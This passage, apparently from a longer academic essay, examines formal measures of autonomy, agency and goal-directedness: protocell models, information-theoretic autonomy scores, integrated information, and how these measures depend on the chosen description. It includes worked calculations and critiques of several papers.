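The simulation in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) shows how the conditions apply to a fully specified system. Barandiaran and Egbert, two researchers from the same group, wanted to compute a norm from the system's own chemistry. In earlier models, the modeller usually imposed a limit, such as a maximum temperature, and the simulated organism died as soon as it crossed that limit, so it could not be in trouble and recover. Barandiaran and Egbert had already worked on this problem in a conference paper, *Quantifying Normative Behaviour and Precariousness in Adaptive Agency* (2011).

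Their protocell, a very simple cell, has a metabolism made of a single substance. Two units of the substance turn one unit of food into a third unit, the reaction can also run backward, and the substance decays. With A for the concentration of the substance and F for the concentration of food, their constants give

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A.

If F stays at 1.4, A can hold steady at 0, 1.76 or 7.57. A protocell that starts with A above 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 decays to 0. The value 1.76 follows from the reaction rates and was not set by hand. But Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction because it has two stable states, so a boundary between life and death was expected.

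Setting the rate of change to zero gives the food level at which a living protocell just holds steady:

F = 0.15A + 2/A.

The lowest value of this expression is about 1.1, so no protocell can live indefinitely on less food. A protocell is in the viable region if it will survive at the present food level, and in the precarious region if it will die unless the food level rises. The normative field is the smallest steady rise in food that would save a precarious protocell. The formula gives a simpler version, in which the food level rises all at once. At a food level of 1, a protocell with A = 3 needs a rise of about 0.12, one with A = 2 needs 0.3, and one with A = 1 needs 1.15. So the norm comes in degrees, as Barandiaran and Egbert wanted.

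In their third region, the terminal one, no change in food can save a protocell. The equation does not produce this region, because a large enough jump in food would rescue any protocell with some of the substance left. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that a membrane might limit how fast food can enter, but the model has no membrane. They define the field as the rise needed before the protocell becomes terminal, so its exact values also depend on a limit the modeller must supply.

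They then let the protocell swim. It moves in a straight line while it senses food increasing and turns in a random direction when it senses food decreasing, with some sensing error. Behaviour follows the norm if its effect on the food supply correlates positively with the normative field. In one set of runs, a protocell swam slightly the wrong way at first, then followed the norm by turning toward the food, but too late to survive. Another made two mistakes and recovered. The printed formula for these runs gives a food concentration of 1 at the centre, too little to live on, while a formula for a later experiment gives 2. The program probably used the higher figure. Even at 2, a protocell with A below 1.09 would die if it reached the centre at once.

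This protocell is probably not an agent by the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and Egbert concede in a footnote that it arguably fails the individuality condition, because a single reaction is too little, and the asymmetry condition, because the food alone drives its swimming. They claim only to have modelled normativity, and even there the protocell follows its norm blindly, steering by F and ignoring A. This works because more food is always better in the model. They suggest making its movements depend on A, so that the metabolism that sets the norm would also help to steer.

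### Autonomy in two bits

The three conditions give a yes or a no. Around the same time, Nils Bertschinger and three colleagues looked for a number, and in *Autonomy* (2008) they proposed a measure of how far a system determines its own next state. If V is the state of the system and E the state of the environment, the measure is

A_m = H(V_t | E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}) − H(V_t | V_{t−1}, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}).

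The first term is the uncertainty about the system's state given the last m states of the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains given the system's previous state as well. A system scores 0 if it behaves at random or if the environment fully determines its state. With m = 1, the measure is what Krakauer and colleagues, including Bertschinger, later called colonial individuality.

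Suppose the environment is one bit, a wind that blows from the left or the right and stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The system is also one bit, either a weathervane that copies the last wind direction or a lamp that ignores the wind and alternates between on and off at each step. The table compares A₁ with a simpler measure, A*, which leaves out the environment and measures only the mutual information between the system's consecutive states.

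| System | A* (bits) | A₁ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Weathervane in the wind | 0.53 | 0 |
| Self-switching lamp in the wind | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp that copies a blinking beacon | 1 | 0 |
| Self-switching lamp that a beacon copies | 1 | 0 |

The weathervane's states are correlated only because the wind's are. Its autonomy is half a bit under A* and, correctly, zero under A₁. In the last two rows, the lamp copies the beacon with a delay of one step in the first case, and the beacon copies the lamp with the same delay in the second. In both cases one is on whenever the other is off, so the records are identical. The lamp counts as a follower in both cases under A₁ and as a leader in both under A*.

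Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues recognized this problem in the working-paper version. They recommend A_m when the system cannot influence its environment and A* when it controls the environment completely, so we must already know which controls the other before we can choose between them. Stopping the beacon would show which, since only the self-switching lamp would keep blinking. The group tried the measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life and the simulated cell of 1974.

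Memory causes a different problem. Suppose a switch records the first wind direction it meets and keeps that setting forever, in a wind that is now random at every step. After ten steps, A₄ gives the switch 1 bit of autonomy, because the last four winds give no information about its setting. If m is large enough to include the first wind, the score falls to 0. Bertschinger (2009), in a summary of the work, reports that autonomy and memory are closely related. We can describe the switch either as independent of the present wind or as controlled by an old one.

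### Ninety-seven small brains

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared these and many other measures on simulated robots. Each robot's brain was a small network of on-off units, with at most four hidden units between sensors and motors. Mutation and selection shaped the connections and the rule each unit followed. The robots had to follow a path on which symbols indicated left and right turns.

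The task had three versions. In the first, each symbol always had the same meaning. In the second, the meanings of two symbols changed at random between trials, so a robot had to find out which was which and remember it. The third used four such symbols. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version and took one robot from the end of each run. All 50 robots from the first version completed every path, as did 31 from the second and 16 from the third. These 97 robots also completed two new paths.

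The measures fall into four groups. Structural measures describe features of the wiring, such as the largest set of units that can all influence one another. Information measures, including A₄ and A*, use records of the robot performing its task. Causal measures use the network's responses when an experimenter sets its units to every possible state. Dynamical measures describe how complicated the activity is and how long it takes to settle when the sensors are held fixed.

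A one-bit example shows how recorded and causal measures differ. Suppose a robot has a memory switch that always stays off during its task. The record shows no variation, so A* is 0. If an experimenter instead sets the switch on or off with equal probability, it keeps either setting, so the causal version of A* is 1 bit.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A₄ and A*, both from recorded activity | 0.85 |
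| A₄ from recorded activity and its causal version | 0.70 |
| A* and its causal version | 0.78 |
| Causal versions of A* and A₄ | 0.93 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Recorded A₄ was close to 0 for nearly every robot in the first task and close to 1 bit in the other two, where the extra bit probably stores the meaning of the symbols. Since A₄ hardly varied within a task, its correlation with A* must come mostly from differences between the tasks. A* had a correlation of 0.99 with the entropy of the network's activity, so it added almost nothing to a measure of how varied that activity was. The highest figure is for two causal measures that differ only in how many past sensor states they include.

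One measure, which estimates how much the hidden units rather than the sensors cause the robot's movements, did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Some robots scored high on it and low on the causal version of A₄.

Equally successful robots differed most sharply in integrated information, or Φ, which measures how far the parts of a network constrain one another as a whole. Albantakis shows the wiring of two robots that completed every path in the second task. In one, signals only travel forward, apart from two hidden units that feed back to themselves, so its Φ is 0 by definition. The other can have a higher Φ because all four of its hidden units belong to loops. The causal version of A₄ also varied considerably among robots that had mastered the same task, while recorded A₄ did not.

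Φ is always zero for forward wiring, so that result illustrates a property of Φ but doesn't test it. The A₄ result could have been different, so it is better evidence that wiring matters to causal measures. But although the robots were equally successful, they did not all move in the same way. Albantakis notes that they had evolved various strategies, so some of the variation may come from behaviour. Two networks that give the same output for every possible sequence of inputs would make a clearer comparison.

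The comparison also covers the score for the robot in the three-cell corridor, the mutual information between what a robot senses and what it does. Any two robots that behave identically must get the same score. The score was lowest in the second task, because a robot that relies on memory depends less on what it currently senses. As a measure of agency, it would therefore give robots lower scores for using memory.

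### What to do when measures diverge

Boden (2008), introducing a journal issue on autonomy, warned that researchers' clarifications of the concept might not be equivalent or even consistent. Albantakis's results support this warning, and she sorts the measures under three headings: self-determination (how far a system sets its own internal states), closure (whether it forms a unit separate from its environment) and agency (whether its actions come from within). If the headings are right, many of the disagreements are no cause for worry, because the measures track different properties, as height and weight do. Theorists should then say which of the three a claim is about instead of asking which measure captures autonomy.

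That does not resolve every disagreement. Recorded A₄ and its causal version are supposed to measure the same thing, but they differ because the recorded version depends on the environment in which the robot was tested, so a theorist has to choose between them. Albantakis prefers causal measures, partly because recorded activity may not reveal whether the system or the environment is in control. The two lamps support her on this point. However, we can distinguish the lamps without looking at their circuits, by stopping the beacon and watching what they do. The example is therefore a reason to intervene on a system's surroundings, but not to think that a robot with loops in its brain is more autonomous than one that would do exactly the same things without them.

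Albantakis draws the stronger conclusion that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. The simulations can't establish this, because someone who thinks that only behaviour matters will reject any measure that scores the two differently. Both sides would need a consequence to argue about, such as whether a measure predicts which robots keep to the path when a sensor fails, or which ones adapt when the symbols change. Albantakis has published the robots and the code for the measures, so others could try this.

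### Autonomy without agency

In *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), autonomy is not enough for agency under any measure. The paper separates four properties that other writers often run together:

- Autonomy is a system's regeneration of the constraints that make it up, while matter and energy flow through it.
- Goal-directedness is a tendency to maintain the conditions for its own survival.
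- Agency requires an internal organization that anticipates possible futures and adjusts the system's dealings with its environment accordingly.
- Open-endedness is the ability to rebuild the variables and norms that define what survival will mean later.

López-Díaz and Gershenson order these by which relations an organization retains, but deny that the order is an evolutionary ladder. They place the 2009 definition among accounts that identify agency with robust goal-directedness. They call such accounts too permissive because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

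The thermostat is a poor objection to Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency. It fails on individuality because it does not produce itself, and on normativity because its user chooses the temperature. They treat autonomy as necessary but not sufficient for agency, since an agent must also adjust its interaction with the environment in a way that helps to maintain itself. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in autonomous systems far from equilibrium.

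The flame is harder to exclude. Heat turns fuel into vapour, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat, so each process depends on another and stops without it. Hot gas rises and draws in fresh air, which keeps the flame burning, and a stronger flame draws in more. Read literally, the 2009 definition seems to include the flame as a self-sustaining network that adjusts its own air supply. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the draught is part of the flame's ordinary exchange with the air and does not change the conditions of that exchange. But they do not specify in their equations which quantities are states and which are conditions.

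Requiring anticipation would exclude the flame, but it might also exclude the bacterium, the clearest example of an agent in the 2009 paper. A bacterium such as *E. coli* keeps going if the concentration of food has been rising. If responding to a recent trend counts as anticipation, the simulated protocell anticipates too, but if it doesn't, the bacterium may not be an agent.

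## How priors, variables and coarse-graining change the answer

Whether a bacterium anticipates depends on what we count as anticipation. Numerical scores have a similar weakness, because we have to list a system's possible actions or outcomes before we can calculate them. Changing the list can change the score even when the system behaves the same way. The next two calculations show how this happens. They are new and do not come from the papers that introduced the measures.

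### One mouse, two lists of actions

MEG scores a policy by how much better a goal predicts it than a random guess does. With two actions, the mouse that always reaches the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Now suppose we split "right" by speed, which gives three actions: left, right fast and right slow. The mouse always runs when it goes right, and the goal is still to get the cheese, at either speed.

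When the cheese is on the left, the goal predicts the mouse's move with certainty. When it is on the right, the goal gives "right fast" a probability of only 1/2. The average log-probability is therefore −½ ln 2, while a random guess among three actions gets −ln 3. The mouse scores

ln 3 − ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.75 nats.

The score rises because the random guess now goes right two-thirds of the time. With 100 speeds for moving right, the same mouse would score 2.31 nats. If we divide "left" into as many speeds as "right", and the mouse again uses only one, the score goes back to 0.69. It is also 0.69 if we leave "left" undivided and define a random guess as going left half the time and right at each of two speeds a quarter of the time. MEG therefore includes a prior over actions, which the analyst sets by deciding which actions to list separately.

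The score also depends on which variables the utility function can refer to. If they include speed, the goal of reaching the cheese fast predicts every move, and the mouse scores ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A low score may therefore only mean that we looked at the wrong variables. MacDermott and colleagues prove a rule for comparing an intermediate outcome with a later one. Suppose the system's decisions tell us nothing more about the later outcome once we know the intermediate one. If we allow any utility function over each outcome, the system then scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one.

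### Four good outcomes in sixteen cells

The second calculation uses optimization power, which measures in bits how unlikely it is to do at least as well by chance. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and 4 of them are good. A system that reaches a good one scores log₂(1,024/4), or 8 bits. Suppose we then group the outcomes into 16 cells of 64, with all the good ones in one cell, and record only the cell. A random outcome falls in that cell with probability 1/16, so the same event scores 4 bits.

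If the four good outcomes are in four different cells, and we count a cell as good when it contains any of them, the score is 2 bits. Grouping of this kind never raises the score, because a cell is at least as probable as the good outcomes inside it, but it can change which of two systems scores higher. A less selective system with 32 good outcomes scores 5 bits on the full list. If all 32 are in one cell, it scores 4 bits after grouping, more than the 2 bits of the more selective system.

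Here the probabilities stay the same, and the score changes because we lose a distinction. Changing the probabilities can have a larger effect. Somebody who used only the labels "good" and "bad" and treated them as equally likely would give the first system 1 bit instead of 8. Coherence also depends on the prior, since a different prior over rewards changed which policy was most coherent in the two-state example.

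### Six formulas for one network

Choosing a formula is also a choice about how to describe a system. Researchers have studied the effects of this choice most closely for integrated information, or Φ, which Albantakis measured in simulated robots. Φ is the central quantity of integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004. Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) classified possible formulas for Φ by three choices with 5, 12 and 7 options, which gives 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties reduced these to a handful.

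*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compares six measures on small networks. The simplest network has two nodes. At each step, a node's new value is 0.4 times the sum of both old values, plus random noise. The noise at the two nodes has correlation c, as it would if some of it came from a common source. We can calculate five of the measures, in nats, from the published formulas.

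| Measure | What it computes | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | How much more the whole predicts about its future than the parts do separately | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Stochastic interaction | Extra uncertainty about the past after splitting the system | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Synergy | Information about the future beyond what the best single part gives | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
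| Geometric | KL divergence from the closest model without links between the parts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Causal density | Average flow of information from one node to another | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The links between the nodes are equally strong in every column. As the noise becomes more correlated, one measure quadruples, one stays constant, two fall toward zero, one becomes negative, and the sixth, which is based on decoding the past from the present, falls to zero. Mediano and colleagues wanted a measure that rises with the strength of the links and falls as the noise makes the nodes more alike. They recommend developing synergy, causal density and the decoding measure because all three do this.

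They then ranked six eight-node networks. Two of these, one with weighted links and one without, came from an earlier search for networks with high Φ. They used the same rule to divide the networks for every measure, so that differences would come from the formulas.

| Measures | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|
| Synergy, geometric | One-way ring, weighted design, two-way ring, small-world, unweighted design, fully connected |
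| Whole-minus-sum, decoding | One-way ring, weighted design, unweighted design, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | Weighted design, one-way ring, unweighted design, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |

The rankings agree much better than the values did. The same two networks rank highest on every measure, and the fully connected one ranks lowest. A simple ring beats networks designed for high Φ because Mediano and colleagues scaled the links to give each network a spectral radius of 0.9, so activity dies away slowly. At 0.5, the value used in the original search, the two designed networks have the highest Φ. Scaling the links changes the systems themselves, not just their description, but we can't compare different networks without deciding what counts as equal strength.

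### A maximum over all descriptions

Supporters of IIT hold that consciousness is an intrinsic property, like mass or charge, so Φ can't depend on how an observer chooses to describe the system. They therefore take the true Φ to be the maximum over all grainings, where a graining is a way to divide the system into components, time into steps and each component's condition into states.

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that this maximum doesn't exist for physical systems in general. For each graining, version 3.0 of the theory assumes that all past states were equally likely and calculates what the present state implies about them. It then compares the result for the whole system with the result for separate parts, using the division into parts that makes the least difference. Barrett and Mediano find three problems with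 this procedure.

The comparison requires a distance between states, and there is no natural choice unless the components are binary. For example, the distance between the states (0, 0) and (3, 4) is 7 if we add the differences, 5 in a straight line, and 4 if we take the larger difference. We also can't make all states equally likely when a variable has no limits, and nobody can set exact limits on a neuron's membrane potential.

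The third problem is that the formula requires the probability of the next state given only the present one, but after coarse-graining, that probability may also depend on the past. Barrett and Mediano's example is a random walker that moves up or down one step at a time, while we record only whether it is above some threshold. On the next step, it stays above with probability 1/2 if it is just above the threshold, and with certainty if it is any higher. To get a single number, we have to assume a distribution for the walker's position. If it is equally likely to be at any of the first N positions above the threshold, the answer is 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.75 for N = 2 and 0.95 for N = 10. As N grows, the answer approaches 1, which would mean the walker never comes back down, although it eventually does.

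Since the theory takes a maximum over all grainings, a single graining with this problem leaves Φ undefined. A defender could exclude such grainings, but brain activity has memory at many of the scales researchers use to model it. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) find in *Integrated information theory* that the memory problem remains in version 4.0. They add that researchers have computed the theory's quantities only for toy systems of binary units assumed to have no smaller parts. The measures applied to brain recordings are proxies for Φ, not approximations, because nobody can bound their distance from an undefined quantity. Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the theory in terms of continuous fields, which Barrett and Mediano had argued could make grainings unnecessary.

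### Does agency depend on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices about how to describe the system. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, which they divide into four conditions.

1. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
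2. Its boundary depends on where an observer draws it.
3. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer chooses.
4. Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on a principle for excluding trivial goals.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count.
6. These choices are arbitrary, so agency depends on the frame.

For the second step, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They admit that this may only be a choice of which system to ask about. A person with a stick weighs more than the person alone, but nobody concludes that weight depends on the observer. The step also conflicts with the original definition, which requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help.

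The third step relies on Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents in causal models. The procedure's answer can change with the choice of variables, and MacDermott and colleagues had already treated a similar result as a counterexample to it. A test that gives two answers about essentially the same situation may be flawed. To reach a conclusion about agency itself, Abel and colleagues would have to show that every adequate test gives answers that vary in this way.

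The fourth step is the strongest. If the reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour is optimal, so we can't identify a goal from behaviour without an extra principle such as simplicity or maximum entropy. The fifth step is weaker. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. The first criterion describes responding and the second describes learning. Once we say which we mean, whether the policy is adaptive no longer depends on the frame.

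The last step depends on the assumption that any choice we have to make is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive power, which would not be arbitrary. Their conclusion is also more general than their premises. The third step is only that the choice of variables matters in some cases, but the fourth covers "nearly all" systems. A rock might still fail to be an agent in every sensible frame. Abel and colleagues describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

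### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion about goals.

1. Measures of behaviour fail when acting at random does as well as pursuing the goal.
2. The same behaviour fits many goals that differ in their details.
3. Examining a system's internals doesn't help, because very different internals can serve the same goal.
4. So a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

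For the first premise, they imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese. Every policy is equally good at getting cheese there, so they infer that every policy counts as directed toward cheese. They acknowledge in a footnote that MEG gives all of these policies a score of 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid. If MEG measures evidence, 0 is the right score, because nobody can learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it where there is none. They also imagine a black hole that the mouse reaches whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 there too if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up.

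The second premise is true. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. We can test some of these alternatives by swapping the cheese for other food, though we can never test them all. But uncertainty about which goal the mouse has need not affect how goal-directed it is, because two goals that predict its behaviour equally well give it the same MEG.

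Rajcic and Søgaard support the third premise with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that goals are not directly encoded. That conclusion is too strong, because the weights fully determine what a network does. Anyone with the weights can run the network on examples from both tasks and see which it does better, unless the same solution works for both.

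A linear classifier can miss information contained in a network's weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, and one task requires their product to be positive while another requires it to be negative. The sign of the product always identifies the task. But no straight line on a plot of one weight against the other separates the networks for the two tasks, because two positive weights and two negative weights both give a positive product. Rajcic and Søgaard also tried a nonlinear classifier, but it may have needed more examples to learn the right combination of weights in a larger network.

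They also argue that the causal diagrams behind MEG can't handle agents that influence one another. In their example, two mice choose at the same time, yet each observes the other's choice, so the diagram contains a loop. If each mouse instead reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and we can measure one mouse's goal-directedness while treating the other's policy as part of the environment. Finding the best strategies for both mice may still take too much computation, but that is a separate issue from whether goals are objective.

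Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They propose studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many agents, but researchers would still have to decide which features of a simulation to record, such as persistence or sensitivity to norms, and how to measure them.

### Three replies

One reply is that dependence on a description is harmless if we make it explicit. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a way of separating a system from its outside, a way of grouping its states, two time horizons and a policy for maintaining it. It compares systems only when all of these match. This makes each comparison clear, but a different set of choices could still reverse the result. Velocity also depends on a frame, but this is harmless because we can convert a speed relative to a train into a speed relative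 to the ground. We can do the same for the mouse, whose score with k speeds for moving right is ln(k + 1) − ½ ln k. Nobody has a general conversion rule for agency, and a conversion for the 16 cells would require knowing where the good outcomes are.

A second reply is that we should use whichever description predicts better. This works when one description leaves out something we want to predict. For example, if we want to predict the mouse's speed, we need the longer list of actions. But both lists predict equally well whether the mouse gets the cheese, and the mouse scores 0.69 with one and 0.75 with the other. We can use predictive power to choose a description only after we have decided what to predict, and even then two descriptions may predict it equally well.

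The third reply is that rankings may hold even when absolute values do not, as they mostly did for the eight-node networks. But MEG's rankings can fail in a simple case where the cheese is always on the right. One mouse goes right 60% of the time, and the other tosses a coin to choose between left and right. Both run whenever they go right.

| Mouse | MEG, two actions | MEG, three actions | Three actions, with a minus sign if worse than random |
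|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right 60% of the time | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.059 | −0.059 |

Splitting "right" into two speeds reverses the ranking. A random guess now finds the cheese two-thirds of the time, so both mice do worse than random, and the coin-tosser scores higher because it is further from random. Making the score negative for mice that do worse than random restores the original order. For a known utility function, this signed score never falls as expected utility rises, so relisting the actions cannot reverse the ranking. We have to prove or check this separately for each measure.

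### Checks that would answer the worry

The most direct check is to keep the behaviour fixed, recompute the score under several reasonable descriptions, and report how much it varies and which rankings change. Published robustness checks usually vary something other than the description. Arghal and colleagues rotated, reflected and transposed their grids and swapped the start with the goal, and none of these changes had a significant effect. Each change preserved the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length, so this is good evidence that the language model had no preference for particular layouts. But the changes altered the model's task, not the researchers' description of its actions, so a measure could pass this test and still change sharply when somebody splits one action into two.

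Rescaling the utilities provably leaves MEG unchanged, but the CliffWorld experiments changed the policy or its task rather than how either was described. Xu and Rivera came closer to testing a prior when they varied the share of states with rewards. Mediano and colleagues tested the effect of using different formulas, as Albantakis did for measures of autonomy. None of these studies split or merged a system's actions or states to see whether its score changed.

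In a toy system, we could try every grouping, since a computer can quickly go through the 115,975 ways to group ten states. However, many groupings would have the same problem as the random walker. If we merge the left and middle cells of the three-cell corridor, a move to the right reaches the right-hand cell only when the robot was in the middle, so the result depends on which of the two merged cells the robot was in. A researcher would have to leave out such groupings or assume how often the robot is in each of the merged cells, and that assumption would be another prior to vary.
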